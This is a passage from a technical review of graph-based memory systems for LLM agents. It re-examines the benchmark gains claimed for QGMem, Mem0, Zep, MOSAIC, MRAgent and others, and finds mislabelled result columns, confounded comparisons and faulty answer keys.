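The version of QGMem without the graph token lacks both the graph vector and everything QGMem learned in training, because the reader is frozen and only the encoder and projector are trained. The gain of 3.95 points could therefore come from the training.

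A trained vector can help without any graph. In prompt tuning, developers put a few trainable vectors in front of the prompt and adjust them until a frozen model does better on a task. The vectors are the same for every question, so they can contain general instructions but no facts about a particular case. He and colleagues compared this method with G-Retriever. Ten vectors raised Llama 2's accuracy from 40% to 63% on questions about the contents of images, and from 41% to 48% on WebQSP. On a third task, judging whether an argument supports a claim, they added only one percentage point.

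QGMem's projector could learn the same thing. Its last step adds b_2, a fixed vector that doesn't depend on the graph. Training could set b_2 to a vector that makes the reader write cleaner JSON or prefer the latest version of a fact, and leave the rest of the token close to useless. A third of the questions were sampled from conversations in which facts change, so training could plausibly teach a general preference for newer facts, which would also fit the large gain on single-hop conflicts. This is only a possible explanation, but the token doesn't need to supply the facts, because the reader already has them in its prompt as labelled triples.

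A fair test would compare the graph token with a free vector trained on the same 1,634 examples. Shuffling the edges, or giving the reader the token from another question's graph, would also help. Liu and colleagues report none of these controls in the main text or the appendix.

*A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?* (Petkar, K and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison with free vectors on other tasks. Its benchmark, CLEGR, has about 54,000 questions about 1,000 invented subway networks. Some questions require finding paths, such as the shortest route that uses only air-conditioned lines. Every reader received the network as text, as QGMem's reader does. Some also received ten graph tokens, and others received ten free vectors trained in the same way.

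On the reasoning questions, GraphToken and TEA-GLM, two methods that use graph tokens, did about as well as the free vectors. G-Retriever did worse, perhaps because it sometimes retrieved the wrong part of the network. Making the networks about three times as large didn't give graph tokens an advantage.

Petkar and colleagues' description of the gains as negligible seems slightly too strong for GraphToken. On a version of the benchmark about computer networks, GraphToken scored 52.3% with Llama 3 8B, compared with 48.2% for free vectors. With the smaller Phi-3 model, the scores were 47.5% and 46.4%. TEA-GLM scored below the free vectors with both models. GraphToken's gain of about four points with Llama is close to QGMem's average gain, so the graph may provide a small benefit. The results also show that most of what a trained token adds can come from training alone.

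Graph tokens helped much more when the text didn't contain the graph. On Cora, where the task is to name a paper's research area, Llama 3 8B scored 87% with GraphToken and 29% with free vectors. On CiteSeer, a similar dataset, the scores were 53% and 18%. The prompt described only the paper being classified, so the model could get information about the papers linked to it by citations only from the tokens. But a simple linear classifier that used the tokens without the language model did nearly as well. The free-vector score on Cora also looks suspiciously low, since *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports 67% for GPT-3.5 without any training on the task.

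### Do readers use the edges?

Several studies have changed or removed the edges and measured the effect on the answers. Most use tasks like Cora's, which test whether information from linked nodes helps to classify one node. Following a chain of facts is a different problem, but a model that ignores edges in this easier task probably won't follow a path of them.

In *When Structure Doesn't Help*, Xu, You and Ma (2025) replaced GraphToken's graph encoder with an ordinary neural network that processes each node separately, so no information passed along the graph's edges. Average accuracy over six datasets was 76.3% with the ordinary network and between 67.1% and 68.2% with three kinds of graph encoder. In predicting whether two nodes are linked, the ordinary network scored 75.2% and the best graph encoder 75.5%.

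The results differed greatly between datasets. On three collections of papers, where linked nodes usually belong to the same category, the ordinary network averaged 87.1% and one standard graph encoder 86.7%. On the other three datasets, where linked nodes usually belong to different categories, they scored 65.4% and 48.3%. A graph encoder mixes each node with its neighbours, which can blur the differences between them. The same could happen in a graph made from dialogue, because it links unlike things, such as people to workplaces and workplaces to dates, although no one has tested this for QGMem.

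Zhang and colleagues attacked the graphs without changing the models. They altered edges around each node, up to the number the node already had. The table shows accuracy on PubMed, a collection of medical papers. The first model is a graph network with no language model, included for comparison.

| Model | What it uses | Original edges | Altered edges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Graph network alone | graph | 80.9% | 23.6% |
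| LLaGA | graph tokens | 92.1% | 60.3% |
| GraphGPT | graph tokens and the paper's text | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| TEA-GLM | graph tokens and the paper's text | 79.5% | 79.2% |

LLaGA depends on the edges because it receives only graph tokens. GraphGPT and TEA-GLM also receive the paper's text, and they perform equally well when the edges are wrong. QGMem's reader needs the graph token no more than these two models do, and perhaps less, because its text also includes the relations.

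The graph tokens do contain information about the graph. When Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network to predict links from LLaGA's graph tokens, it did about as well as one trained on the encoder's original output. LLaGA and GraphGPT also assigned some attention to their graph tokens in all the layers examined. So the information can still be in the tokens after projection and not affect the answer.

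Training on one task can also make a reader respond to graph tokens in a fixed way. When Zhang and colleagues asked LLaGA for the least likely category of a paper, it nearly always gave the same answer as when asked for the most likely one. Training on more varied instructions helped with the kinds of instruction it covered, but not with this one. QGMem trained its token on one prompt format and three types of question, so the token might not work as well with a different prompt.

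Two other studies shuffled the connections between nodes. *Attention Mechanisms Perspective* (2025) found almost no effect on performance, even though training had changed how much attention the models gave to the nodes. *LLM as Graph Kernel* (2026) found a small effect in its own model, RAMP, on CiteSeer. RAMP scored 74.8% with the correct graph and 74.4% with neighbours shuffled within that graph. A text-only model also scored 74.4%. When the researchers gave each CiteSeer paper neighbours from an unrelated graph, RAMP's accuracy fell to 73.1%. The study concludes that RAMP actively reasons over the structure. The drop shows that RAMP uses its neighbours, but the correct graph improved accuracy by only 0.4 points over text alone.

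Large activations, meaning unusually large numbers in a token's vector inside the reader, are also an unreliable sign that a graph token matters. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for the graph tokens with the largest activations in *When Graph Tokens Sink*. In LLaGA, the top two were always padding, which the system inserts when a node has too few neighbours. Removing them lowered accuracy on Cora from 88.4% to 88.0%, while removing two other tokens at random lowered it to 80.5%. TEA-GLM has only five graph tokens, and the choice of which ones to remove made little difference on two of three datasets.

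These experiments used fairly small readers, mostly with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and none tested conversational memory, so they don't show that QGMem's token lacks structure. But in the closest comparisons, where the reader also had the relevant text, graph tokens added a few points at most, and altering the graph's edges often made no difference. QGMem's ablation alone is therefore weak evidence that its reader uses the graph's structure.

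### Readers that can't take a graph token

A graph token has to enter the reader as an input embedding, and users can't access the input embeddings of models offered only through an API. The projector also has to match the reader, so Liu and colleagues trained the graph module for Llama 3.1 8B as well as for Qwen3-8B. They gave GPT-4o-mini the memories and the graph as text.

The comparison of the three readers covered LoCoMo, LongMemEval-S, single-hop conflicts and the shortest BEAM conversations. With GPT-4o-mini and no graph token, QGMem averaged 70.1%, 13.8 points above the best other system. With Qwen3-8B and the token, it averaged 64.6% and led by 13.6 points. Without the token, its average with Qwen3-8B would fall to 60.7%, still 9.7 points ahead. With Llama 3.1 8B, QGMem led by only 5.3 points, even though that reader also had a graph token.

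## What gains do graph memory systems report, and against what?

QGMem's average lead over other memory systems is much larger than the gain from its graph token, because QGMem also extracts, searches and reranks differently. Most reported gains for graph memory likewise come from comparing whole systems that differ in many ways besides the graph. The Mem0 paper came closest to isolating the graph's effect by testing its system with and without a graph.

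### Mem0 with and without its graph

In *Mem0*, Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025) tested a plain version of their memory system and a graph version, Mem0-G, on LoCoMo with GPT-4o-mini. The judge accepted 66.9% of plain Mem0's answers and 68.4% of Mem0-G's. The paper reports a gain of around 2%, which is relative. The absolute gain is 1.6 points, or 24 of the 1,540 questions.

Both versions scored below the 72.9% that GPT-4o-mini got by reading the whole dialogue. Plain retrieval reached 61.0% at best, but Chhikara and colleagues limited it to at most two pieces of dialogue, which totaled about 512 tokens in its best setting. Mem0-G gave the reader 3,616 tokens.

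The paper's table shows the graph lowering the multi-hop score from 51.2% to 47.2%, but the table's labels seem to be wrong. Weighting the four category scores by the usual number of questions in each gives plain Mem0 an average of 62.1%, not the reported 66.9%. The averages for both versions match the reported totals only if the labels are switched as shown below. Memobase, another memory system, publishes test output with the same switched labels and the question counts beside them.

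| Actual question type | Label in the Mem0 paper | Mem0 | Mem0-G | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-hop (841) | Open domain | 72.9% | 75.7% | +2.8 |
| Multi-hop (282) | Single hop | 67.1% | 65.7% | −1.4 |
| Open-domain (96) | Multi-hop | 51.2% | 47.2% | −4.0 |
| Temporal (321) | Temporal | 55.5% | 58.1% | +2.6 |
| All (1,540) | Overall | 66.9% | 68.4% | +1.6 |

With the labels corrected, the graph still scores lower on multi-hop questions, but only by about four questions out of 282. The whole gain comes from single-hop and temporal questions. Chhikara and colleagues explain the drop in their "single hop" column by arguing that relations add little when the answer is in one turn, but this can't be right if the column contains the multi-hop questions.

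Even this pair isn't perfectly matched, because plain Mem0 gave the reader only 1,764 tokens, about half as many as Mem0-G. The extra text might have helped whether or not it came from a graph.

*Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a second comparison of the two versions, from HaluMem. The graph version answered 54.7% of questions correctly on the Medium set, compared with 53.0% for plain Mem0. On the Long set the scores were 32.4% and 28.1%, but both versions had stored only 2% to 3% of the facts they should have, so they were hardly working as memory systems.

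### MOSAIC's 30-point lead

Zhao and colleagues' own system is called MOSAIC but is unrelated to the benchmark of that name mentioned earlier. The system sorts stored information into events, personal attributes and relationships, links them in a graph, and checks each new fact against its neighbours for contradictions. It scored 89.4% on LoCoMo and beat Mem0 by 30.4 points on multi-hop questions.

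Zhao and colleagues took both Mem0's scores and the category labels from the 2025 paper, so they compared MOSAIC's score on the 282 multi-hop questions with Mem0's score on the 96 open-domain questions. The table below compares scores on the same questions.

| Question type | MOSAIC | Mem0, same questions | Lead as reported | Lead on same questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-hop | 92.9% | 72.9% | 25.7 | 19.9 |
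| Multi-hop | 81.6% | 67.1% | 30.4 | 14.4 |
| Open-domain | 78.1% | 51.2% | 5.2 | 27.0 |
| Temporal | 90.3% | 55.5% | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| All | 89.4% | 66.9% | 27.2 | 22.5 |

In the corrected figures, the multi-hop lead is the smallest of the four. Before the correction, Zhao and colleagues had presented the large multi-hop gain as evidence that following edges helps a system combine distant facts.

The remaining 14.4 points don't measure the graph's effect either, because MOSAIC used Qwen3.5-Plus, a model from February 2026, while the Mem0 scores came from the much older GPT-4o-mini. Zhao and colleagues don't report what Qwen3.5-Plus would score if it read the whole dialogue instead of using a memory system. In tests by Memori Labs, a company that sells a memory system, a model given the whole dialogue scored 87.5% on LoCoMo, which is close to MOSAIC's score.

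Bao and colleagues repeat the mislabelled columns in their comparison table for GPT-4o-mini. Memobase lists Zep's scores in yet another order, and the figure under "multi-hop" fits the 321 temporal questions.

### MRAgent and the model that drives it

In MRAgent, a language model chooses each step of the graph search. Its test was fairer because Ji and colleagues ran every system with the same model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, MRAgent scored 84.2% on LoCoMo, and the best other system, Mem0, scored 68.3%. The "up to 23%" in the abstract is this 15.9-point gain as a percentage of Mem0's score. On LongMemEval, MRAgent scored 73.0% and the best other system scored 54.9%. Neither comparison includes a full-context baseline.

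MRAgent's smallest gain with Gemini was also on multi-hop questions, where it scored 75.2% and Mem0 scored 68.8%. It led by 17 to 27 points on the other three question types. By token F1, Mem0 was slightly ahead on multi-hop questions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead of Gemini, MRAgent's multi-hop lead over Mem0 grew to 14 points.

Ji and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the graph on multi-hop questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning during the search. Reasoning helped every version they tried it on, and they call it a primary factor in the gains. Without reasoning, the richer graphs did better than the simpler ones, so the structure seems to contribute too.

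The choice of model can matter as much as the design. When Ji and colleagues kept the memories Gemini had written but used Claude for retrieval, the LongMemEval score rose from 73.0% to 86.8%. When Liu and colleagues ran MRAgent with a small model, Qwen3-8B, it scored 43.5% on LoCoMo and 23.2% on LongMemEval, compared with 42.2% and 26.0% for Mem0. MRAgent's large lead nearly disappeared on LoCoMo and became a deficit on LongMemEval. A small model may be bad at choosing where to search next, since MRAgent found only 56% of the annotated evidence on LoCoMo, while Mem0 found 83%.

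### Questions that span areas of a user's life

*EngramaBench* (Acuña, 2026) reports a graph advantage on one kind of question, those that combine two or more areas of a person's life, such as work and family. The benchmark has five invented people, each with 20 conversations covering five such areas. GPT-4o answers the questions for every system. On the 30 questions that combine areas, the graph system Engrama scored 0.653, compared with 0.629 for GPT-4o reading all the conversations and 0.527 for GPT-4o using Mem0.

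Engrama's lead over full-context amounts to less than one question out of 30 (0.024 × 30 = 0.7). It also depends on a component that runs after the search and turns the retrieved evidence into the kind of answer the question asks for. Without this component, Engrama scored 0.603, below full-context. It still led Mem0, but the two systems also extract different things from the conversations.

On the whole benchmark, Engrama had a weighted score of 0.537, compared with 0.619 for full-context. One weakness was questions with false premises, which the system should decline to answer. Engrama scored 0.80 on these, full-context 0.975 and Mem0 1.0. Acuña attributes this to following several edges, which can bring in facts that seem to fit the false premise. For example, a question about Mara's holiday in Spain might bring back her job, the summer closure and someone else's trip to Spain, and the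 reader might combine them into an answer.

Acuña built both the system and the benchmark, and keeps Engrama's scoring formulas confidential, so other researchers can't rebuild it to check the result.

### One system, many scores

Most of these papers use Mem0 as a baseline, so we can compare its scores across them. All the Mem0 results below are for its original design without the graph.

| Reported by | Reader | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
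| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chhikara and colleagues, repeated by Bao and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 66.9% | – |
| Bao and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | 64.2% | 66.4% |
| Ji and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.3% | 53.0% |
| Ji and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.0% | – |
| Liu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 42.2% | 26.0% |

The lowest scores come from the smallest reader, Qwen3-8B. Mem0's search found 83% of the evidence in Liu and colleagues' LoCoMo test, so missed evidence probably doesn't explain most of its wrong answers there. The stored statements may have left out the detail needed, or Qwen3-8B may have failed to use it. The reader also received less text, an average of 656 tokens of memories per question compared with 1,764 in Chhikara and colleagues' test.

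The choice of reader model can't explain all the variation in scores. Mem0 scored lower on LoCoMo with GPT-4.1-mini than with GPT-4o-mini, although GPT-4.1-mini scores higher when both models read the full dialogue, so something else about the setup must have differed.

Comparisons between whole systems change many things at once. The extractor determines which facts are stored, the embedding model affects which of them the search finds, and the prompt affects how the reader uses them. Any of these can change the score by more than the 1.6 points that separate Mem0 from Mem0-G. In the MEME experiment described earlier, for example, a more detailed prompt made a far bigger difference with the same retrieved text. The amount of text also varies between systems. In Chhikara and colleagues' comparison, a system called LangMem gave the reader 127 tokens per question and Zep gave it 3,911. Papers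 also use different judges, so identical answers could get different scores.

### The dispute over Zep's score

Zep's developers first compared it with MemGPT, an earlier memory system, on the Deep Memory Retrieval benchmark. Zep's *Redefining State of the Art Agent Memory* reports scores of 94.8% for Zep and 93.4% for MemGPT with GPT-4-Turbo. The MemGPT score comes from MemGPT's own paper. Zep's developers acknowledged that newer models had exposed the benchmark's limitations and emphasized LongMemEval instead, where they reported accuracy improvements of up to 18.5%.

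Chhikara and colleagues scored Zep at 66.0% on LoCoMo, just below Mem0. Zep's *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* disputes this and reports 75.1%. It argues that Mem0's team gave both speakers the user role, which could make Zep treat them as one person whose identity kept changing. It also says the team put dates in the message text instead of the field Zep uses to reason about time. Both mistakes would harm a graph in particular, since it has to attach each fact to the right person and date.

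Zep corrected its own article because it had miscalculated the score. According to Hebb Mind, a competing memory system, an audit reduced a Zep claim of 84% to 58.4%, and Mem0 accused Zep of misconfiguring Mem0. Hebb Mind also cites a user who ran Mem0's public test code with GPT-4o-mini and got only about 20%. Memori Labs gives Zep 79.1%, and Zep now advertises 94.7%. Some of the increase may be real because the product has changed, but the early figures differ mainly because people set up the test and calculated the score differently.

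### Faults in LoCoMo

Part of the problem is LoCoMo's answer key, in which penfieldlabs found 99 faulty answers. One answer is a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the dialogue mentions only "this beauty" and the image caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears only in a search phrase that the annotators used to find the photo, and memory systems never see that phrase. In another case, someone says "last Saturday" on a Thursday and the key gives the date of the Sunday. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker, which penalizes systems that correctly track who said what.

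Zep adds in its article that some LoCoMo questions have more than one right answer. For example, one asks when a person went camping, but the person went in both July and August. Zep also objects that LoCoMo doesn't test facts that change, such as a person's job.

The answer key has 99 wrong answers, so a perfect system should score about 93.6%. If Zep's 94.7% covers the same 1,540 questions, then at least 17 of its accepted answers were to questions the key gets wrong. For each of those, either Zep made the same mistake as the key or the judge accepted an answer that didn't match it.

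penfieldlabs found that the judge caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but usually accepted vague answers that had the right topic and none of the details. This could hide an important weakness of graph systems, because their triples often omit details even when they preserve the topic.

### Mem0 drops labelled relations

Mem0 later dropped the kind of graph it had tested in 2025. Its *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) describes a new design that adds facts but never updates or deletes them, because overwriting had sometimes destroyed useful information. The system also links memories that mention the same person, place or concept. When a question mentions one of these, memories that mention it rank higher.

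Mem0's *Graph Memory* still calls this a graph, but explains that it doesn't record labelled relations such as "manages". It says Mem0 leaves them out so that users don't have to run a separate graph database or define a set of relations. Mem0 doesn't claim that labelled relations made the answers worse.

The company has also changed what it calls the new method. In an earlier version of Mem0's *Open Source* migration guide, it calls entity linking "built-in graph memory". In a later version, it says the open-source software no longer has graph memory and that its entity matching is "unrelated to graph memory".

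Entity linking has the same limit as Sun's scoring rule. It doesn't follow connections from one entity to another, so a question about Mara doesn't raise the score of the sentence about the clinic's summer closure. In the open-source version, entity matches can only reorder memories that the embedding search has already found.

Mem0's scores nevertheless rose from 71.4% to 92.5% on LoCoMo and from 67.8% to 94.4% on LongMemEval. On LoCoMo's multi-hop questions, the score rose from 70.2% to 95.4%, so a system can do very well on these questions without labelled relations. The category labels appear to be correct, since the old design's category scores average 71.4% when weighted by the standard question counts. Mem0's *Platform* migration guide gives slightly lower totals for the new design, 91.6% on LoCoMo and 93.4% on LongMemEval.

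We can't tell how much entity linking contributed, because Mem0 also rewrote the extractor, added keyword search and began storing what the assistant said. The last change probably explains why accuracy on facts stated by the assistant rose from 46.4% to 98.2% on LongMemEval.

The new design does much worse on BEAM's 10-million-token conversations. It scored 26.1% on questions that combine sessions, 20.2% on the order of events and 16.3% on reasoning about time. Mem0 concludes that matching facts and entities isn't enough for these tasks, and that the system needs a better representation of how events relate. Such a representation would bring back more structure, though not necessarily as triples.

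### The case for testing whole systems

The builders respond to these criticisms that nobody uses a graph by itself, and that users run a complete system whose parts depend on one another. Acuña calls what a system remembers and how it structures those memories "inseparable design questions". A graph may need a particular extractor to work well, so putting the same facts into a graph and a flat list could be an unfair test of both. Zep advises customers to treat benchmarks as a rough guide and offers software for testing memory on their own conversations. Mem0 argues for tests with realistic limits, and used fewer than 7,000 tokens per question for its 2026 results. It warns that a larger context window or a stronger model can raise scores on LoCoMo and LongMemEval without any improvement in the memory system.

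Comparing whole memory systems helps someone choose a product, provided that the test uses the reader model they plan to use. MRAgent is far ahead of Mem0 with Gemini but not with Qwen3-8B, so a ranking from one reader model may not hold for another. Such a comparison doesn't help a developer decide whether to add a graph to an existing system, because the winning system's advantage might come from its extractor or its prompt, which the developer could copy without building a graph.

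## When everything else is held equal, does a graph beat flat search?

To decide whether to add a graph, a developer needs a test that changes only the graph and keeps the extractor, embedding model, reader and prompt the same. Three experiments from 2026 come close, but their results seem to conflict. In one, a graph raised accuracy by 13 points or lowered it by 6, depending on what the reader received. In another, the graph found more of the evidence, but the answers hardly changed. In the third, the graph led to worse answers than flat search. Differences in what each system stored and how much of the original dialogue reached the reader explain most of the apparent conflict.

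### One search, two kinds of text for the reader

Hu and colleagues compared a flat index with a graph on both sets of LongMemEval. GPT-4o-mini wrote the memories for both, the embedding model was the same, and GPT-4o answered the questions. Neither index included the raw dialogue, so both searches had to rely on the written memories.

The flat index had one entry per session, made up of a summary, a list of facts and some keywords, all embedded as a single vector. The graph had a node for each entity, such as a person, an event, a date or a quantity. Each node had a short description, which the system updated when the entity came up again. To rank the sessions, the system compared the question with these descriptions. If several sessions tied because they shared an entity, it ranked the one linked to the most matched entities first.

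Hu and colleagues then ran each index in two ways. In one run, the index only located sessions, and the reader received the full text of the top five. In the other, the reader received the top 20 index entries and none of the dialogue.

| LongMemEval set | What the reader received | Flat index | Graph | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| S | 5 whole sessions | 76.0% | 89.2% | +13.2 |
| S | 20 index entries | 75.2% | 69.0% | −6.2 |
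| M | 5 whole sessions | 63.8% | 75.4% | +11.6 |
| M | 20 index entries | 62.0% | 59.2% | −2.8 |

On the S set, the graph's accuracy was 20 points lower when the reader received entries instead of sessions, although the search used the same graph both times. The graph's entries are much shorter than the flat index's. Going by the paper's storage figures, an entity description averages about 23 tokens and a flat entry about 270, so 20 descriptions come to roughly 460 tokens and 20 flat entries to roughly 5,400. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the flat index gave the reader far more information. They didn't repeat the test with equal amounts of text, so we can't conclude that descriptions are worse than session notes of the same length. The graph scored only 6 points below the flat index with about a twelfth of the text, which is arguably a good result.

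Short descriptions can also leave out the link the reader needs. One user asked how much a painting of a sunset was worth compared with what they had paid for it. The graph search returned the right fact, that a "flea market find" was worth triple the price, but none of the 20 entries identified the find as the painting. The reader replied that it had no specific information about the painting. The flat index returned the same fact along with a summary of a conversation about art history, and the reader answered correctly.

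The 13-point gain with whole sessions is harder to explain, because retrieval improved much less. The top five sessions contained the evidence for 96.9% of S questions, up from 92.8%. These percentages match 406 and 389 questions out of 419, not 500, apparently because the retrieval score leaves out questions with no evidence in the user's own turns. So the graph search succeeded on 17 more questions, but the reader answered 66 more correctly (446 out of 500 instead of 380). A second flat index, which also searched the raw sessions, succeeded on 398 of the 419, but the reader's accuracy with it was 75.6%, no better than the 76% with the first flat index.

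So better search can't account for all of the gain. The graph may have brought in fewer distracting sessions, or something else may have differed between the runs. The paper is also inconsistent about the reader, which is GPT-4o in the main results and GPT-4o-mini in the appendices. The M results are easier to believe because recall and accuracy rose by similar amounts, 10.5 and 11.6 points.

The graph improved accuracy much less with weaker models. In a test that used an older embedding model and had Llama 3.1 8B both write the memories and answer the questions, the graph raised recall on the S set from 90.5% to 93.6%, but accuracy only from 61.4% to 62.0%. On the M set, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 54.8%.

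Whether the graph wins can also depend on which flat index it is compared with. On HaluMem, where the reader received only index entries, the graph scored 63.2% with the GPT models and the flat index scored 56.5%. But an appendix reports 66.4% for a simpler flat index, which gave every summary, fact and keyword its own vector and never updated them.

### Edges or better index entries?

The search in those comparisons never followed the graph's edges. Hu and colleagues had tested doing so earlier, found that it made little difference, and left it out. The 13-point gain therefore came from searching entity descriptions, which a developer could keep in a flat list.

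Their earlier tests help separate the two. The next table shows how often the top five sessions contained the evidence, with Llama 3.1 8B as the extractor. All three graph searches expanded by one edge.

| Index | S set | M set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flat, one entry per session | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Graph linking similar sessions | 84.2% | 60.4% |
| Graph of triples, searched by entity name | 91.2% | 66.1% |
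| Graph with entity descriptions | 93.3% | 76.6% |

The last two graphs both connect entities by labelled relations, but the question is compared with a bare name in one and a description in the other. On the M set, switching from names to descriptions took the graph from 4.5 points below flat search to 6 points above it. Linking similar sessions hurt results on both sets, because expansion brought in many irrelevant sessions and the system had no reranker to remove them.

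One question shows why descriptions help search. A user asked what they had cooked for a friend a couple of days earlier. Searching by name returned entities such as "recipe ideas", "meal prep ideas" and "couple of days", none of which mentioned the dish. Searching by description returned an entity called "last weekend", described as when the user made a chocolate cake for a friend's birthday party. That entity is a short note about an event, and the search found it because it resembles the question.

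In a separate test on the S set, expansion made almost no difference with the best ranking rule. The top five sessions contained the evidence for 96.4% of questions with or without expansion, and the figure for the top ten rose from 99.0% to 99.3%. With a simpler rule, which ranked each session by its own similarity to the question, expansion lowered the top-five figure from 95.5% to 86.2%. Expansion had little room to help on the S set because so little evidence was missing without it. But it didn't improve the score on the harder M set either, where the graph with descriptions scored 76.6% in runs with and without expansion.

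Building such descriptions still involves some of the work of building a graph, because the system has to align entities and combine what the user said about each one. By session 20, Mara's description might read "the user's sister, who works at the Halden clinic", and the clinic's might read "Mara's workplace, which shuts for the summer on 3 July". A question about when the user's sister is off work overlaps with both. The search could reach session 20 without following an edge, because the extractor joined the facts in pairs when it wrote the descriptions. Hu and colleagues didn't test descriptions without this merging, so we don't know how much of the gain depends on it.

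Adding more kinds of structure doesn't seem to help either, at least for documents. In *How Much Structure Should Agentic Graph Memory Build for Text Retrieval?*, Kashyap, D’Souza and colleagues (2026) compared two graphs on 250 MuSiQue questions, using the same reader and the same version of HippoRAG 2's search. The full graph had entities, events, relations between events and a layer of general concepts. The smaller one kept only the entities, their relations and links to the passages. Token F1 was 44.6 with the full graph and 49.9 with the smaller one. AutoSchemaKG's developers, whose method was used for the full graph, had found almost no difference between the two in their own tests (47.3 and 47.2).

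Kashyap and colleagues think that the search mainly uses connections between entities and passages, so the other layers add noise. A search designed to use events might get more out of the full graph. They ran no significance tests, and some of their other results on these 250 questions were 8 or 9 points higher than on the full set of 1,000. We also can't tell from their study whether a graph beats flat search, because their flat baselines searched articles that a language model had compiled from the documents, not the documents themselves.

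### More evidence, almost the same answers

Sun ran the most tightly controlled of the three experiments, on all 1,986 LoCoMo questions. Flat search and graph search used the same turns, embeddings, prompt and reader. Both gave the reader the original turns, so only the choice and order of those turns could differ. As a check, Sun ran flat search with the graph built but unused, and it returned the same turns in the same order as ordinary flat search for every question.

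| Turns returned | Evidence recall, flat | Evidence recall, graph | Answer F1, flat | Answer F1, graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 59.4% | 64.2% | 39.9 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 68.9% | 74.5% | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 25 | 79.7% | 84.5% | 42.1 | 42.6 |
| 50 | 86.7% | 90.3% | 42.1 | 41.8 |

In the main comparison, with a cutoff of 25 turns, the graph raised evidence recall by 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 5.8). Answer F1 rose by 0.5 points, but the interval ran from −0.6 to 1.6, so the true effect could be a small gain, a small loss or zero. The pattern was the same at the other three cutoffs.

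This doesn't show that the extra evidence was useless, because the test could hardly have detected the effect of such a small gain in recall. With flat search, going from 5 turns to 50 raised recall by 27 points but F1 by only 2.2. At that rate, the graph's 4.7-point gain in recall would raise F1 by about 0.4 points, close to what Sun measured. The rate is only a rough guide, since extra turns also bring in distracting text.

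One likely reason is the reader, GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model that Sun limited to 32 tokens per answer. Another is the scoring. When asked how long Mel and her husband have been married, in a run that missed the relevant turn, the reader wrote a long wrong answer that shared enough words with the reference to score 0.43. When the search found the turn, the reader correctly answered "5 years" and scored 0.36. Also, 446 of the questions are adversarial. The graph search found at least 80% of their evidence, but F1 on them was only 8 to 11, so more than a fifth of the test had little chance of showing a benefit.

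We can also ask what produced the gain in recall. Removing the entity scores from Sun's rule lowered recall by 4.8 points, which is the whole advantage over flat search. Removing the scores passed to neighbouring turns lowered it by 1.7, and removing the links between speakers and their turns by 1.5. (These effects overlap, so they don't add up to the total.)

A system could do much of this without a graph. Fetching the turns before and after a match requires only their order, and matching entities is similar to a keyword search that gives more weight to rare names. Sun's flat baseline used embeddings alone, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the graph would still beat a system that combined embeddings with keyword search. Switching to a different embedding model lowered the graph's recall by 2.0 to 2.3 points, almost half of what the graph had gained, while switching to a different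 extractor changed it by less than half a point.

### When the graph replaces the dialogue

Rusu, Khanzadeh and Alalfi (2026), in *Selective Forgetting*, tested a graph that kept none of the original wording. They built a new graph for each of LongMemEval's 500 questions from that question's history. GPT-4o-mini extracted the graphs, answered the questions and judged the answers. The graph search picked up to five seed nodes, followed edges up to two steps from them to collect a maximum of 15 nodes, and gave the model the result as text. Flat search gave the same model the five raw turns most similar to the question.

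The graph did worse than flat search. Its F1 was 0.417, compared with 0.468, and the interval for the difference runs from −0.085 to −0.016. The judge accepted 45.4% of the answers with the graph and 53.6% with flat search. The last column of the next table gives these percentages as numbers of questions.

| Question type | Questions | Flat search | Graph | Change in correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
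| Stated by the user | 70 | 92.9% | 77.1% | −11 |
| Stated by the assistant | 56 | 91.1% | 60.7% | −17 |
| Preference | 30 | 36.7% | 23.3% | −4 |
| Changed facts | 78 | 59.0% | 51.3% | −6 |
| Several sessions | 133 | 43.6% | 39.8% | −5 |
| Timing of events | 133 | 27.8% | 29.3% | +2 |
| All | 500 | 53.6% | 45.4% | −41 |

Of the 41 lost answers, 28 were to questions about a single fact that the user or the assistant had stated in one session. These questions often depend on the exact wording. Flat search returns the assistant's reply itself, but Rusu and colleagues suggest that when the extractor breaks the reply into entities and relations, the graph can fail to record which item the assistant recommended or emphasised.

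Hu and colleagues' graph also did poorly on questions about what the assistant had said. They built it only from the user's messages, so it had no nodes for anything that only the assistant had said. They also filtered out uninformative messages. With the stronger extractor, the filter was stricter and the graph did even worse on these questions. Rusu and colleagues' extractor read the assistant's turns and was instructed to save the recommendations and factual claims in them, but this didn't prevent the loss.

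The two methods were almost level on questions about several sessions or about timing, where a graph should have the best chance. The graph got two more of the 133 timing questions right, but its F1 on those questions was slightly lower. It got five fewer multi-session questions right. Both differences are too small to mean much, though Rusu and colleagues describe timing as the graph's one improvement and argue that events with dates suit a graph well.

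Both methods started from the same number of items, five nodes or five turns, but not necessarily the same amount of text. A node has a title, a short description and perhaps some attributes, while an assistant's reply can run to several paragraphs. Flat search therefore probably gave the reader more text, though the paper reports no token counts. Rusu and colleagues say that their result describes one pipeline with one small extractor, not graph memory in general.

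Hu and colleagues' results allow nearly the same comparison. On the S set, their graph scores 69.0% when the reader sees only its entries, and their flat index scores 76.0% when the reader sees whole sessions. This 7.0-point loss is close to the 8.2 points that Rusu and colleagues measured with their judge. With Llama 3.1 8B, the loss is 9.6 points. The two papers reached opposite headline conclusions mainly because Hu and colleagues gave the reader the dialogue in both conditions, while Rusu and colleagues gave it the dialogue only with flat search.

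| Experiment | Reader's text with flat search | Reader's text with the graph | Effect of the graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
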